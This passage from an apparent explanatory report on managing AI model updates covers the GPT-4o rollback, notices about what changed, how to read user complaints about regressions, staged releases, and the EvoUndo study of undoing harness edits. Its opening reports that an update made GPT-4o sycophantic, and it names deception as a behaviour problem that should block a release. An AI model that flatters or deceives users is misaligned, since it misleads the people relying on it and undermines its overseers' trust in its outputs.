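By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. It can therefore be worth preparing a quick temporary fix even when the old version is available.

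OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when they are hard to measure and user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to experts' hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI's account gives no figures for the tests or the increase in sycophancy, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning signs were.

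### Telling users what changed

OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. Microsoft similarly argues that users need explanations of how a model has changed when making it compatible would reduce its accuracy too much.

The value of a specific notice is easy to calculate if users follow it. Suppose the payments are those of the box-sorting game, where a correct result earns 4 cents and an uncaught error costs 16 cents, and all ten broken tasks are again among 20 travel bookings.

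| What the user does after the update | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Keeps relying on the agent for the same 140 tasks | 360 cents |
| Learns that bookings have become unreliable and does all 20 by hand | 480 cents |
| Also learns which 20 tasks now work, and delegates them | 560 cents |

The last user earns as much as before the update. A notice should therefore describe both improvements and losses in terms that users recognise. For example, "Check the dates on bookings with more than one traveller" is more useful than "improved planning".

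There is little direct evidence that real users would respond this well. None of the user experiments described earlier compared a specific notice with no notice after an update to a working agent. In Solomon and colleagues' study, a general warning didn't stop most people from accepting harmful updates, but most rejected them after watching both versions in the situations where their scores differed most. This suggests that an example of the changed behaviour will help more than a general warning, although participants were deciding whether to accept an update, not when to rely on an updated agent.

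### When users complain

Users may notice faults that the tests missed, so their complaints deserve attention. In May 2026, users said that GPT-5.5 had become worse in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. According to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex then confirmed that two bugs had lowered quality over the previous 48 hours. Complaints about Claude Code had also proved correct a month earlier, when Anthropic traced part of the problem to a new limit it had set on the length of the agent's messages.

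The complaints about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are harder to interpret. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技, reported that praise had turned to complaints within days of the release. Users said the model had become less capable, and some believed OpenAI was sending their requests to a weaker one. The article suggested a shortage of computing power as the cause. It also said OpenAI had begun to fix the problem, but its evidence was a new version of the app and comments from users who found it somewhat better. It gave no before-and-after test results and quoted no confirmation from OpenAI.

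Several causes could produce the same complaints. The model's weights or instructions might have changed, another model might have answered, or the service might have been overloaded. Users might also have started asking harder questions. Each cause needs a different remedy, and restoring an old model would fix only some of these problems.

快科技 described a web page that checked which model was answering. It set three random challenges and compared the answers with known patterns in the "random" numbers each model produces. Such a test might reveal a substitution among GPT models, but it can't show that the expected model has become worse at a user's work.

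A service fault can look like a regression too. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a user reported that GPT-5.6 had suddenly started malfunctioning around September 1, 2026. OpenAI's support staff confirmed an outage at that time. The user said problems continued after the outage ended, so it may explain only some of them.

People are also poor judges of whether a model has changed. In Mohanty and colleagues' experiment, participants reported a change slightly more often when there had been none than when there had been one. An operator who receives a complaint should therefore get the original request and the record of what the agent did, then run the request several times on both versions.

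A staged release makes complaints easier to interpret because the operator can compare complaint rates for the two versions over the same period. Suppose 10% of users have the candidate and they send 30 of the 100 complaints. They complain nearly four times as often as the other users, which is a good reason to pause the release. But if users know which version they have, their expectations could account for some of the difference.

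### Why restoring old files may not undo an update

An update's effects may have spread beyond the files it edited by the time an operator decides to withdraw it. Suppose an agent has used a new booking skill for a week. The agent has saved notes that assume the new skill, a later update has changed a settings file that the skill's update had also changed, and a background process that the skill started is still running. Restoring the old skill file would leave the notes and the process in place. Restoring the whole harness from a week-old backup would remove the notes but also erase the later update.

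EvoUndo, Sah and colleagues' system, requires every edit to come with a tested way to undo it. Let *s* be the state of the harness before the edit, *m*(*s*) its state afterwards, and *w*(*s*) a record of the old values that the undo procedure *u* will need. The procedure works if

*u*(*m*(*s*), *w*(*s*)) ≈ *s*,

where ≈ means that the parts that matter are the same again. If an edit changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the record has to include the 30. If the harness had no time limit before, the procedure has to delete the setting. When an edit starts something new, such as a network connection, the system also records what it started so that the procedure can close it.

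A procedure that works on one harness can fail on another that already has a setting or tool with the same name, so the researchers tested each procedure on 10 visible starting states and 40 hidden ones. Half the hidden states were unlike the visible ones, and a procedure had to work on at least 19 of the 20 in each half.

The open model gpt-oss-120b attempted one edit for each of 600 tasks. It produced 478 useful edits, meaning ones that did what the task required, but 197 of those failed the undo tests. No useful edit to simple settings failed, but 75 of the 76 useful edits to middleware did. Middleware is a chain of components that process requests in order, so undoing an edit to it means restoring the order as well as the components.

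Conventional repair, which gave the model feedback and four attempts at each failure, fixed none of the 197 failures. Starting again without feedback fixed six. For most of the failures, the model lacked the operations it needed, such as one for restoring a component to its old position. Using the original operations, a programmed solver that could see the full state found a working procedure for only 48. After the researchers added operations for middleware, files, connections and event handlers, the solver succeeded on 191.

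The model's own results depended on both the operations and the feedback.

| Feedback to the model | Fixed with original operations | Fixed with added operations |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fault and part affected | 0 of 197 | 180 of 197 |
| Exact places and values still wrong | 38 of 197 | 167 of 197 |

With the added operations and the simpler feedback, 461 of the 600 tasks ended with an edit that was both useful and reversible, up from 281. More detailed feedback raised that number when the operations were limited but lowered it when they weren't. A smaller test with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, didn't show that drop.

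Stricter testing made the procedures safer but rejected more good ones. On 300 new tasks, raising the number of visible starting states from two to 20 cut the share of wrongly accepted procedures from 16.8% to zero, but also cut the share of successful repairs from 49.7% to 35.0%.

A simpler method did better when the system could save and restore the old values directly. In another test, the researchers made one edit, then a second valid edit, and tried to undo only the first.

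| Method | Second edit changed a different part | Second edit changed the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a copy of the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only what the first edit touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the whole harness always failed because it erased the second edit. EvoUndo never succeeded where the second method failed. For ordinary settings and files, an operator can therefore save the old value of everything an edit changes and restore only those values. EvoUndo's procedures are meant for cases where direct restoration is impossible, but Sah and colleagues haven't shown that the procedures work better there. When later edits change the same part, both methods fail about half the time, so it is safer to undo the later edits first and then reapply the ones worth keeping.

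Neither method can undo what the agent did outside the harness. If the agent sent wrong invoices because of a faulty update, the operator has to find them in the agent's records, correct them and tell the customers.
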